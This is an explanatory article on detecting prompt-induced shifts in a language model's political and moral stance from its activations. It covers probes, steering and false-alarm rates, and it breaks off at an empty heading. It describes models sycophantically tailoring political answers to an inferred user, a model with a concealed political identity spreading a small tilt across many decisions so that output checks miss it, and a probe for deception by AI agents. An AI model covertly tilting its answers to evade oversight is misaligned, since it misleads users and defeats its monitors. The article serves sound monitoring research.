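# Detecting prompt-induced shifts in a language model's moral and political stance from its activations

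## What a stance shift is and how activations are used to detect it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Every token depends on the prompt, which consists of the user's message, the conversation so far and any system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). Besides the subject and tone of an answer, a prompt can change which side the model takes on abortion or taxation, which of two job applicants it picks, or how harshly it judges a lie. Some prompts do this openly, by telling the model to answer as a conservative or a liberal. Others do it as a side effect, or are designed to do it but are hidden from the user.

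The usual safeguard is an output classifier, a program or second model that judges only the finished text, for example as biased, harmful or neutral. Researchers have also tried using the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with liberal or conservative positions, or with approval and disapproval. If that pattern shifted whenever a prompt shifted the model's positions, it could be used to detect the change even where each answer looked acceptable. Whether it does has to be tested, and it is easy to reach the wrong conclusion because many things besides the model's own position also affect the activations.

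### A change in answers, measured against a baseline

A stance shift is a change in a model's moral or political judgments or choices when it answers the same questions under a given prompt instead of a baseline prompt. This definition describes only behaviour, so it applies whether or not the model believes anything.

On a question with a fixed set of answers, a model gives each answer some probability under the baseline prompt and another under the new prompt. The shift on that question is the distance between the two distributions, and the shift that the prompt causes is the average over many questions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's values as distributions over answers and compares them with two measures. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the most probable answer changes. It doesn't capture changes in probability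 that leave the top answer the same, such as when a model splits its probability 10 to 90 between two options under one prompt and 40 to 60 under another. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, does capture these changes.

Neither measure shows whether a shift is to the left or the right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measure direction by comparing a model's answers with those of real survey respondents. They put to six models the 500 questions from a Pew Research panel on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and counted how often a model's answer was closer to the Democrats'. With no preamble, the share was 70–77%, depending on the model. When they added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," it fell to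 14–43%. A preamble from a self-described academic auditor changed the share by no more than five percentage points, so the models were responding to the politics of the added sentence, not just to the presence of a preamble.

The baseline prompt needs as much care as the changed prompt, because even a bare prompt implies a particular kind of person asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear, without stating that person's identity, the models named the Democrat-coded option 75% of the time. Asked to describe that person, they mostly named a researcher, pollster or academic. Drawing on earlier work, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats measured ideology as a product of the interaction rather than a fixed property of the model. A stance shift is therefore always a difference between two prompts, neither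 of which is neutral.

### How a shifted model gets past a text check

An answer can favor one side without containing a false or offensive sentence, for example through the order and emphasis of its points. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that one-sided framing and selective evidence can bias an answer even when each fact is correct, and the company's grading model scores "asymmetric coverage" separately from openly stated opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with one flag for loaded contrasts or uneven hedging and another for leaving out one side's facts.

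Graders can look for such things but have trouble catching them. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) built a media bias detector from several cooperating language models. It disregards any charge of bias that isn't supported by a quotation from the text. This is a sensible guard against false accusations, but it is a handicap when the bias lies in an omission, which can't be quoted. On a test set of 1,000 expert-labelled sentences, the detector missed about 18% of the biased ones. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) finds that current models have a poor to moderate ability to judge political bias in text.

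Another difficulty, which better graders would not remove, is that some tilts appear only across many answers. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the neutrality of one response from the neutrality of a system across all its inputs and outputs. For example, a single refusal to discuss a politician is neutral, but a model that refuses only when the politician belongs to one party is not. Similarly, suppose a model chooses between two equally good applicants, and a prompt raises the rate at which it favours the one with the more conservative background from 50% to 55%. Each decision would still be defensible. By a standard power calculation, a test at the 5% level would need roughly 1,600 decisions under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model with a concealed political identity could spread its influence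 this way.

It helps to compare a model's answers with each other. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, does this with its "Paired Prompts" method, which pairs a model's answers to opposed requests on the same topic. The result still depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that a GPT-5 grader sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer looked neutral but had not engaged with the request.

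### Unstable answers as ground truth

Training or testing an internal detector requires labels for whether each prompt shifted the model's stance. These labels come from the model's answers, which also change for reasons unrelated to politics. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists paraphrase, answer format and the order of the answer labels among the factors known to change a measured position, alongside persona, user identity and model version.

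The movement is often large. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions, reversed the order of the answer options, and asked for a number instead of the option's text. These changes frequently moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between different countries' human populations on the same questions. Shen and colleagues found that, for some models, reading the probability of "A" with or without a leading space (two different tokens) could change the top answer on more than half of the questions. Larger models' answers were more stable in their tests, but not stable enough to rely on a single prompt.

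Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, give a way to keep the sources of variation apart. They ran the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, in 300 prompt configurations on eight models and in 14 languages, and split the variance of each coordinate into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a configuration + variance between configurations

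Variance within a configuration comes from the model's uncertainty about its answer to a fixed prompt. Variance between configurations comes from factors such as wording, language and answer format, and a claimed stance shift has to be distinguishable from this second variance. Debevc and colleagues also point out that a score at the centre of the scale can be misleading. Their design averages over reordered options, so a model that answers at random, or always picks the first option, scores exactly at the centre. Since most models start left of centre, a prompt that only confused the model would appear to move it to the right.

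Shen and colleagues tested whether a model's survey answers predict its judgments in everyday situations. They wrote scenarios to match survey questions, such as whether to take in an ageing parent, and asked models to rate the possible actions. The correlation between a model's survey answers and its ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. A detector trained on questionnaires may therefore predict little besides questionnaire answers. It is safer to label prompts by the kind of decisions one cares about, to ask in several formats, and to use the same formats under the baseline and the changed prompt.

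### What the model computes before it answers

Today's language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. For each token a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream; in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, it has 4,096 numbers. Each layer takes in this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, small units that fetch information from earlier tokens, and part from a feed-forward block that works on one token's vector at a time. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, write the step, in simplified form, as a sum:

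stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The larger the product, the more probable it is that the token comes next. "Activation" can mean the residual stream or the output of a single attention head. Kim and colleagues used the outputs of heads, of which Llama 2 7B has 32 in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

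The residual stream at the end of the prompt alone determines the first token of the answer, so a prompt that changes that token must also change the residual stream there. This change is a trace of the shift, but it may not lie along one fixed direction, and something other than a stance shift could also produce it.

The second, more serious worry is that the activations may carry several stances at once. Suppose a user who describes himself as a conservative Republican pastes in an editorial for public health insurance and asks the model to compare two candidates for office. The activations may carry the editorial's liberal stance, the user's conservative stance, and the stance the model will take in its comparison. A detector of stance shifts is meant to detect only the last.

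Models keep track of other people's beliefs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model retrieves what a character in a story believes about an object when the character has not seen it change. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports attention heads that mostly encode what an all-seeing observer would believe, and others that encode the beliefs of both the observer and a character. A probe meant to detect the model's political stance could easily detect its representation of the user's views instead. This error is harder to notice because the user's politics often change the model's answers too, as Törnberg and Schimmel showed. If the two always changed together in a test set, a probe that detected only the user's identity would appear to detect stance shifts perfectly. The test set therefore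 needs cases in which the user states an identity and the model's answers don't change.

Assigned roles raise the same problem, because a role that changes the model's judgments is a stance shift by the behavioural definition, whether or not anything deeper has changed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that prompts that reliably made Llama 3.3 70B adopt a historical figure's identity barely changed a truth probe's scores, although false claims that suited the character scored somewhat higher than other false claims. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) got a very different result on contested questions in *Persona Perspectives*. They trained three kinds of morality probe on Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, then told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. For actions that conservatives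 usually defend, the probes' median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal prompt and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

The two experiments differ in subject matter and in where they read the activations. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. Either difference could account for the gap. Subject matter probably explains a good part of it, since Kozlowski and colleagues' probes also stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements under both roles.

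In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated ethical from unethical answers. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything in reverse, the direction flipped, so that ethical answers scored as unethical and vice versa. They suggest that the direction may never have represented ethics, only whichever answer the situation called for. That is a defect in a probe for ethics, but it may be an advantage in a detector of what the model is about to do, as long as the user knows which of the two they have.

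### Ways to find a direction

A direction is a vector *w* in activation space that represents a concept. The simplest way to compute one, called a difference of class means, is to average the model's activations on examples of each of two classes and subtract one average from the other. Kozlowski and colleagues built 33 axes this way, including liberal–conservative and good–bad, each from ten pairs of opposed words. The result reflects any average difference between the classes, including unintended ones. If the liberal examples are about climate and the conservative ones about taxes, *w* will partly point from taxes to climate. A direction is spurious if it predicts the training labels through something other than the intended concept. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used class means to distinguish test prompts from real use. To guard against spurious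 directions, it compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

A linear probe learns *w* from labelled examples instead. Where the label is a number, ridge regression chooses the *w* that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where hᵢ is the activation for example i, yᵢ its label, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a vector with thousands of entries could fit a few hundred examples perfectly and learn nothing. Kim and colleagues used this method with the voting scores of US lawmakers as labels. Where the label is yes or no, logistic regression turns w·h plus a constant into a probability. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements, after rescaling each entry of the activations to a common spread. Regression can learn to discount a confound such as topic, but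 only if the training data contain examples in which topic and label come apart.

A probe can also be built from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers can guess what a feature means from the texts that activate it, then combine a handful of features into a probe. Kozlowski and colleagues combined eight into a probe for truth. Although its features could be inspected, this probe was less robust than the others on uncontroversial statements. Its accuracy fell from 97% with no system prompt to 88% under the conservative one, while the other probes remained accurate.

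Steering uses a direction to write where a probe reads. During generation one adds the direction to the activation, or removes it, and watches the output. In the version that Kozlowski and colleagues used, the new activation is

h′ = h ± α‖h‖ŵ

where ŵ is the direction scaled to length 1 and α = 0.33, so that the push is a third as long as the activation itself. If the answers follow, the direction has some influence on them. It does not follow that a prompt which shifts the model's stance does so through that direction.

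### From a direction to an alarm

A detector needs a direction, a layer, a token position (usually the last token of the prompt) and a fixed set of moral or political questions. For each question one records the activation *h* and computes the projection score s = h·w. By itself the score means little. A question about gun control may score high because of its topic, and Sturgeon and colleagues note that even the chat formatting shifts the level of a probe's scores. So one runs the same question under the baseline prompt and subtracts:

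d = s(new prompt) − s(baseline prompt) = (h_new − h_baseline)·w

If a question scores 2.1 under the baseline and 2.6 under the new prompt, *d* is 0.5 for that question. The prompt's reading is the average of *d* over all the questions. To set a threshold, one computes this reading for a large collection of harmless prompts and picks the value that only, say, 5% of them exceed in either direction.

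Subtraction removes what the two runs share, such as the topic of the question, but leaves the effects of the new prompt's length, its style, and any mention of a party or description of the user. The harmless collection therefore has to include prompts that have these features but don't change the model's decisions. If it contains only cooking questions and requests for code, the detector will flag prompts just for mentioning politics.

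A subtler problem with keeping *w* fixed is that a prompt may change how concepts relate to each other. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on their liberal–conservative and good–bad axes. With no system prompt, a word's positions on the two axes were unrelated (correlation 0.02). Under the liberal prompt, words nearer the liberal end also tended to be nearer the good end (0.75), and under the conservative prompt, words nearer the conservative end did (0.79). These figures do not directly show what a fixed *w* would do, because the axes were rebuilt under each prompt, but they suggest that a detector may give a misleading result if it assumes a prompt only shifts activations along one line.

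### When shifts are rare

Suppose the detector catches 90% of the prompts that shift the model's stance and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 100 of 10,000 prompts shift the stance, the detector catches 90 of them and also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Of its 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%. To raise that share to half without missing more shifts, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

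Published results usually give a different figure, the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A detector can have a high AUC and still be of little use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of detector to find deception by AI agents rather than stance shifts. Their probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms on neutral turns, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. Applied to the 10,000 prompts above, those rates give the following results:

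| Detector | False-alarm rate | Caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| False-claim probe | 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| False-claim probe | 2% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| False-claim probe | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

If anything, the comparison makes the probe look better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn, and a long conversation has many turns in which one could occur. They had only 37 positive cases, but fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct at each of the three thresholds. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would be impractical to use.

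Accuracy is more obviously misleading. The detector in the worked example classifies about 95% of prompts correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99% correctly. Correlation, the usual metric for probes with numerical labels, measures whether the scores rise with the labels. Adding the same constant to every score could push every prompt over the threshold without changing the correlation, so a high correlation doesn't show where to set the threshold or how often an alarm would be false. All three metrics also depend on the test set. If every conservative user in it receives conservative answers, a probe that detects conservative users will score as well as one that detects a change in the model.

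## A liberal–conservative probe trained on US lawmakers

Several experiments on reading politics from activations build on one by Kim and colleagues, who used US lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores as labels. The scores run from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Political scientists compute them from each lawmaker's votes in Congress, so lawmakers who usually vote together get similar scores. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide themselves which views are conservative, or how conservative they are.

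### From names to scores

Kim and colleagues wrote one prompt for each of 552 members of the 116th Congress (2019–2021), counting the president. The prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and supplied the start of the answer, for example "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that". They gave these prompts to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, which is Llama 2 with further training on conversations. For each prompt, they recorded the output of every attention head before the model had written any of the statement. They then fitted a separate ridge probe to each head, training it on half of the lawmakers and testing it on the other half, then swapping the halves.

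They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if a probe puts the lawmakers in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

| Rank correlation | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best head with a non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
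| Shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, same 32 heads | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

With about a thousand heads to choose from, some probe will look good by chance. To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers and retrained the probes, which gave correlations of about 0.15. They also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which can detect curved patterns that a linear probe misses. The network did slightly better in Vicuna, slightly worse in Mistral and the same in Llama 2, so a projection score, which only measures position along a straight line, loses little here.

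The correlations are less impressive than they look, because Congress is so divided. The two parties were close to equal in size, and nearly every Democrat had a lower score than nearly every Republican. About three quarters of the variation in rank is then between the parties and one quarter within them. For a probe that separates the parties perfectly, this gives

rank correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × (rank correlation within a party)

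Such a probe would reach 0.75 even if it ordered the members of each party at random. On the same assumption, the correlations of 0.846 to 0.885 correspond to only about 0.4 to 0.55 within a party. The probes seem to distinguish moderates from hardliners, but most of their success could come from separating Democrats from Republicans. A detector built from them might detect a prompt that moves a model from one party's positions to the other's but miss one that moves it from the centre-left to the far left.

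### How much comes from the name alone

By the end of each of these prompts, the model has processed a politician's name and is about to write in that politician's voice, probably about politics. The name, the role and the upcoming content all correlate with the same score, so the probe could have learned to detect any of them.

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, removed the role and the political content from the prompt. Nourji asked three models to reverse the letters of each lawmaker's name and print only the result, then trained new probes on the activations. The best heads still reached 0.771 in Llama 2 7B, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833 under the original prompt. A name is evidently enough for a model to compute something close to party membership, even when the task doesn't require it.

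This does not fully show that the original probe responds to names, because Nourji trained separate probes for the letter-reversing task. The most predictive heads also differed somewhat between the two tasks. When Nourji ranked all heads by how well they predicted the scores, the rankings for different Congresses correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, while the rankings for political prompts and for letter reversal correlated at only 0.48 to 0.62. Asking for a political statement apparently has some effect beyond that of the name. Applying the original probe, unchanged, to the letter-reversing prompts would be a more direct test. If Republican names still scored as conservative, a detector using that probe could raise an alarm whenever a user mentioned a senator.

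Zhang (2026) ran a similar test with pictures in a master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, using Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text. Zhang took a direction learned from politicians' names, showed the model official portraits of 550 members of Congress and asked it to describe each in one sentence. The average projection score over a portrait correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58. Describing a portrait doesn't commit the model to a political view, so the score must have come from the picture. The model may have recognised some of the faces, as Zhang suggests, or picked up on traits that are more common in one party, such as being a woman.

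### From lawmakers to news outlets

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, and the models had probably seen many of them in training, so a probe could have succeeded by retrieving a memorised number. Kim and colleagues tested this with 400 popular US news outlets, which have no voting record. They used outlet ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst rate each article. They prompted the models for a statement from a news source and began the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that". Without retraining, the 32 best heads ranked the outlets with correlations of 0.720 to 0.798 with the Ad Fontes ratings.

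The transfer to news outlets is good evidence against memorised scores, since the direction must capture something that lawmakers and outlets have in common, but that could be a political reputation. A model can represent Fox News as conservative in the same way that it represents a Republican senator as conservative, and both prompts contain little besides a well-known name. The transfer therefore doesn't show whether the direction would detect a conservative answer when the prompt names no person or outlet.

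The results are much less consistent outside the United States. Kim and colleagues applied the Llama 2 probes to 411 political parties, again by name, and found an overall correlation of 0.531 with the parties' left–right positions. The correlation was 0.920 in New Zealand and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some countries. Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004 and reached correlations of only 0.415 to 0.667. Probes for US Congresses from the same years reached 0.798 to 0.874, so the age of the data can't be the main reason for the lower European results. The models may have seen less text about European politicians, or European politics may fit the American liberal–conservative axis badly.

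### The balanced-essay problem

Kim and colleagues also applied their probes to text without lawmakers' names. They asked the models to write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, without telling them to take a side, and computed a score at every token. In one essay, Mistral first described the benefits of immigration and then the problems that opponents see in it. The scores from one of its best heads were liberal in the first part and conservative in the second. In an essay on abortion, the scores were liberal in the argument for a woman's right to decide and conservative in the argument against abortion.

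The direction therefore reflects more than names, but the result is a problem for detecting stance shifts. The scores changed with the side being described, even though the prompt was the same throughout each essay and an essay that sets out both sides in turn doesn't change its position halfway through. Kim and colleagues interpret the scores as the perspective that the model implicitly adopts while writing. Perhaps the model does simulate each camp in turn, or perhaps the head simply tracks the content of the sentence, but in either case the score changes a great deal without any change in stance.

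In the abortion essay, the model reports both arguments, including the advocates' argument about a woman's right, and then asserts that the right to choose is a fundamental human right. The reported argument had already produced liberal scores before the model took that position. To be useful here, a probe would have to score the same opinion differently depending on whether the model asserts it or attributes it to someone.

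All of this is based on a few examples. Kim and colleagues call the check qualitative and leave a systematic one to future work, so nobody knows how often the scores follow the side being described. They also scored 90 essays per model that were written without any political instruction. The average score was 0.054 in Llama 2, 0.048 in Vicuna and 0.143 in Mistral, with standard deviations several times larger, at 0.349, 0.356 and 0.649.

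All three averages are slightly conservative, which is odd because the same models' unsteered statements came out as somewhat liberal in the steering experiment described below. The prompts were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat a score of zero as politically neutral.

Averaging the probe's score over a whole answer would remove much of the variation, but the average would mostly reflect how much space each side gets, which an output classifier could measure from the text. Taking the score at the end of the prompt, as in the training data, keeps the essay from affecting it. An editorial that the user pasted into the prompt might still affect the score.

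### Steering the essays

To test whether the direction influences what the models write, Kim and colleagues added each probe's weights to the output of its head at every token the model generated:

x′ = x + α σ θ

Here x is the head's output, θ the probe's weights, σ the typical spread of that head's outputs and α the steering strength, with positive values steering the model in the conservative direction. Each model completed a statement beginning "Regarding immigration, I believe that", or the same opening with one of eight other issues. Three models, nine issues, seven strengths from −30 to 30 and six choices of how many heads to steer gave 1,134 essays.

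GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay on a seven-point scale. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rating was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and weaker for free speech and trust in science.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's ratings of the essays. Its agreement with human raters was high (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the comparison used only 21 essays and the average rating of ten people. All 21 essays came from Llama 2, the model that responded most strongly to steering. The ratings for the other two models had no human check, even though the effect was smaller there and a mistaken rating would matter more.

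Steering can also change the rated slant of an answer without changing the model's position. Llama 2 did change its position on same-sex marriage, supporting it when steered left and writing that marriage should be between a man and a woman when steered right. But it approved of a US law promoting nuclear energy in both cases, stressing communities that had suffered environmental damage when steered left and independence from Russian and Chinese fuel when steered right. A rater can see this difference in slant, but a test that measured only whether the model supports the law would not detect it.

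The intervention works only within a limited range of strengths. Beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent. The choice of layers mattered even more. In Llama 2, steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540 between strength and slant, while steering heads in the last 11 layers gave almost none (−0.022).

Yet some of those late heads predict the lawmakers' scores very well. One in layer 26 of Llama 2 reached 0.840, ranking seventh among all 1,024 heads. Evidently a head can predict the label well even when intervening on it doesn't change the answer, so predictive accuracy is a poor guide to which heads matter for the model's decisions. A late head could still be useful for a detector, because it may carry a record of something that earlier layers have already acted on.

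### Bias labels, votes and rewrites

A few partisan phrases can change an essay's rating, so essays are an easy test of steering. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, the conference paper that preceded the thesis, Zhang (2025) tried the same kind of steering on three other tasks. Zhang fitted lawmaker probes to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and steered between 8 and 96 attention heads.

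The first task was to judge whether a political statement leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o mini had written 240 such statements in the names of members of Congress, on subjects such as abortion, the border wall and military aid to Ukraine. Llama 2 called most of them conservative when steered to the left and liberal when steered to the right. Steering seems to have moved the point from which the model judged others. The correlation between steering strength and Llama 2's average label was between −0.72 and −0.99, depending on the number of heads. According to Zhang's caption and examples, a negative correlation means that steering to the left produced more "conservative" labels, but the numerical coding stated in the paper implies the opposite. Qwen behaved similarly except with 16 heads.

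Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite. In four of the five settings, steering it to the left made it call more statements liberal, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.94. Zhang suggests that this model doesn't separate its own leaning from the leaning it perceives in a text. The reversal matters for detection because the same movement along the direction can push two models' judgments in opposite ways, even when their lawmaker probes are equally good. A rise in the projection score therefore can't be used to predict which way a model's decisions will go without knowing the particular model.

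The correlations also overstate how orderly the effect is. Each is calculated from only seven points, one per steering strength, and each point is an average over all the statements. A value near 1 or −1 means that the labels changed steadily with strength, but not that they changed much. The individual labels show how large the effect was in Llama 2.

In the second task, the models chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump while answering as a liberal or as a conservative. As liberals, they chose Biden almost regardless of steering. As conservatives, they responded more to steering, but the effect differed between models. Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen hardly moved, and Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right. Zhang concludes that voting may depend on representations other than the liberal–conservative direction, or that safety training may keep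 steering from changing the answers. Zhang adds that the assigned role may already have pushed the activations so far that steering makes little difference.

A simpler explanation is that the question has a right answer, since any model with accurate information about American politics should predict that a liberal would vote for Biden, whatever the model's own leaning. So the task is a weak test of whether the direction affects the model's own choices. A better test would leave out the role and ask the model to make a choice itself, such as which of two policies to recommend.

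In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements to be politically neutral, and GPT-5 judged the results. Steering the model to the left made the rewrites more liberal, and steering it to the right made them more conservative. When Zhang steered the model to the left, its rewrite of a statement about transgender students and privacy added a passage on "systemic oppression". With steering to the right, the rewrite of the same statement became partly incoherent. GPT-5 could detect the slant from the text alone, so this is not a case in which activations revealed something that an output classifier missed.

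### Old models and newer ones

The three models in the original experiment date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters each, so they are much older and smaller than the systems most people now use. Kim and colleagues repeated the probing, but not the steering, on Gemma 2 2B, an even smaller model from Google, and again found predictive heads in the middle layers. Nourji and Zhang extended the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Zhang's picture experiments extended it to Qwen3-VL. Nourji points out that no one has tested whether the pattern holds in much larger models.

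Other work has changed this method for newer models. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts instead of lawmakers' scores, and steered the model with the difference between the class means instead of the probe's weights. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes for the same model on tweets by members of Congress.

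Kozlowski and colleagues ran the largest-scale study, using eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Ministral 3 families. They measured how the relations among their 33 word-based axes differed between a liberal and a conservative system prompt. These differences were similar across models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.84. Newer and larger models therefore seem to organise American politics in similar ways. But the study built its axes from opposed words and rebuilt them under each prompt, rather than training a probe on lawmakers. None of these experiments tested whether a lawmaker probe, fitted once and then left unchanged, would respond to a change of system prompt.

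## A preference probe tested under changed system prompts and assigned roles

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a study from the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, tested a frozen probe on Gemma 3 27B under changing prompts. The study looked at which tasks the model prefers, a simpler quantity than ideology. "Prefers" means only that the model picks one task over another when it has to choose. Unlike the lawmaker studies, this one measured the model's choices again under each new prompt, so it can show whether the probe's score and the model's behaviour change together.

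### From choices to a scale

In each trial the prompt contained two tasks, and the model had to choose one and complete it. The researchers drew 10,000 tasks from five collections, among them real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. That many tasks make about 50 million pairs, so they compared each task only about 15 times, favouring pairs whose estimated scores were close. From the choices they fitted a utility μ for each task, so that

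P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84% and a difference of 2 gives 98%. Repeating the procedure three times produced utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Mathematics and fiction ranked high, and harmful requests ranked low.

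The researchers then gave the model each task on its own and recorded the residual stream after layer 31 of 62, at the marker that opens the model's turn. They fitted a ridge probe to predict the task's utility from this vector and tested it on new tasks, for which they had run a second round of comparisons. The predictions correlated at 0.86 with the measured utilities and correctly identified the model's choice in 77% of pairs. The ceiling for this accuracy was about 87%, because the utilities themselves don't fit all of the model's choices.

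To check that the probe hadn't just learned to recognise topics, the researchers left out one of twelve topics at a time during training and tested the probe on the missing one. The correlation was still 0.82. A probe trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the wording of a task, reached only 0.35.

That comparison makes the internal probe look better than it is. A commenter pointed out that the embedding model had just 22 million parameters, less than a thousandth of Gemma's size. With a far larger embedding model, the text probe nearly matched a probe on the base version of Gemma (the model before its training as an assistant), which had scored 0.63. This reduces the internal probe's lead on new topics from 0.47 to about 0.2. The post's author conceded in reply that even this lead might have a mundane explanation, since training as an assistant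 may simply teach a model to gather information about the task at that marker.

### Prompts that change what the model likes

If a task's probe score changes while the task stays the same, the task's wording can't explain the change. To produce such changes, the researchers wrote 16 prompts, such as "You hate cheese". For each of eight new topics, including cheese, cats and gardening, one prompt told the model it liked the topic and another told it the opposite. For every task, they compared the change in how often the model chose it with the change in its probe score. The two changes correlated at 0.65 across all tasks and at 0.95 across tasks about the topic in the prompt.

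The higher figure is partly due to the design. Half the prompts raise the appeal of their topic and half lower it, so a probe that got only the direction of each change right would correlate strongly with the choices. In a stricter test, the researchers measured the utilities again under each prompt. The new utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with the original ones, so a probe that kept measuring the original preferences would have done very badly. The frozen probe reached a correlation of 0.63 with the new utilities and picked the right task in 66% of pairs. It tracked the changed preferences, though less accurately than it had predicted the default ones.

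Two further sets of prompts make it less likely that the score moved only because the prompt attached praise or dislike to a word that recurred in the task. In one, the researchers told the model that it hated cheese and then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese, which pits a disliked subject against a type of task that the model prefers. In the other, they praised the subject and called the type of task tedious, or the reverse. On the tasks concerned, changes in score still correlated with changes in choice at 0.86 and 0.88. In the same team's later and fuller paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) argue that such a prompt doesn't determine how the model will weigh the subject against the type of task, so the probe must be tracking how the model itself resolves the conflict.

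The subtlest test used ten-sentence biographies that differed in a single sentence. In one version that sentence expressed a fascination with a topic, such as TED talks on AI, and in another it expressed a dislike of it. Testing 20 topics in two biographies gave 40 comparisons, each covering 50 tasks. The probe ranked the task that matched the changed sentence first in 36 comparisons and second, behind a similar task, in the other four. When Gilg and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen 3.5 122B, a much larger model, the matching task came first in 26 of 28 comparisons.

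This result is encouraging for detecting hidden instructions, because changing one sentence in ten was enough to produce it. But each set of 50 tasks contained one that matched the changed interest. A detector's fixed questions would likewise have to cover whatever subject a prompt had altered.

The prompts also all address the model as "you", so they don't test whether the score stays the same when a user writes "I hate cheese" and the model's choices don't change. Gemma has no separate place for a system prompt, so in the later paper the instructions came at the start of the user's message. This may make the user's preferences especially hard to tell from the model's.

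### Roles that the probe misreads

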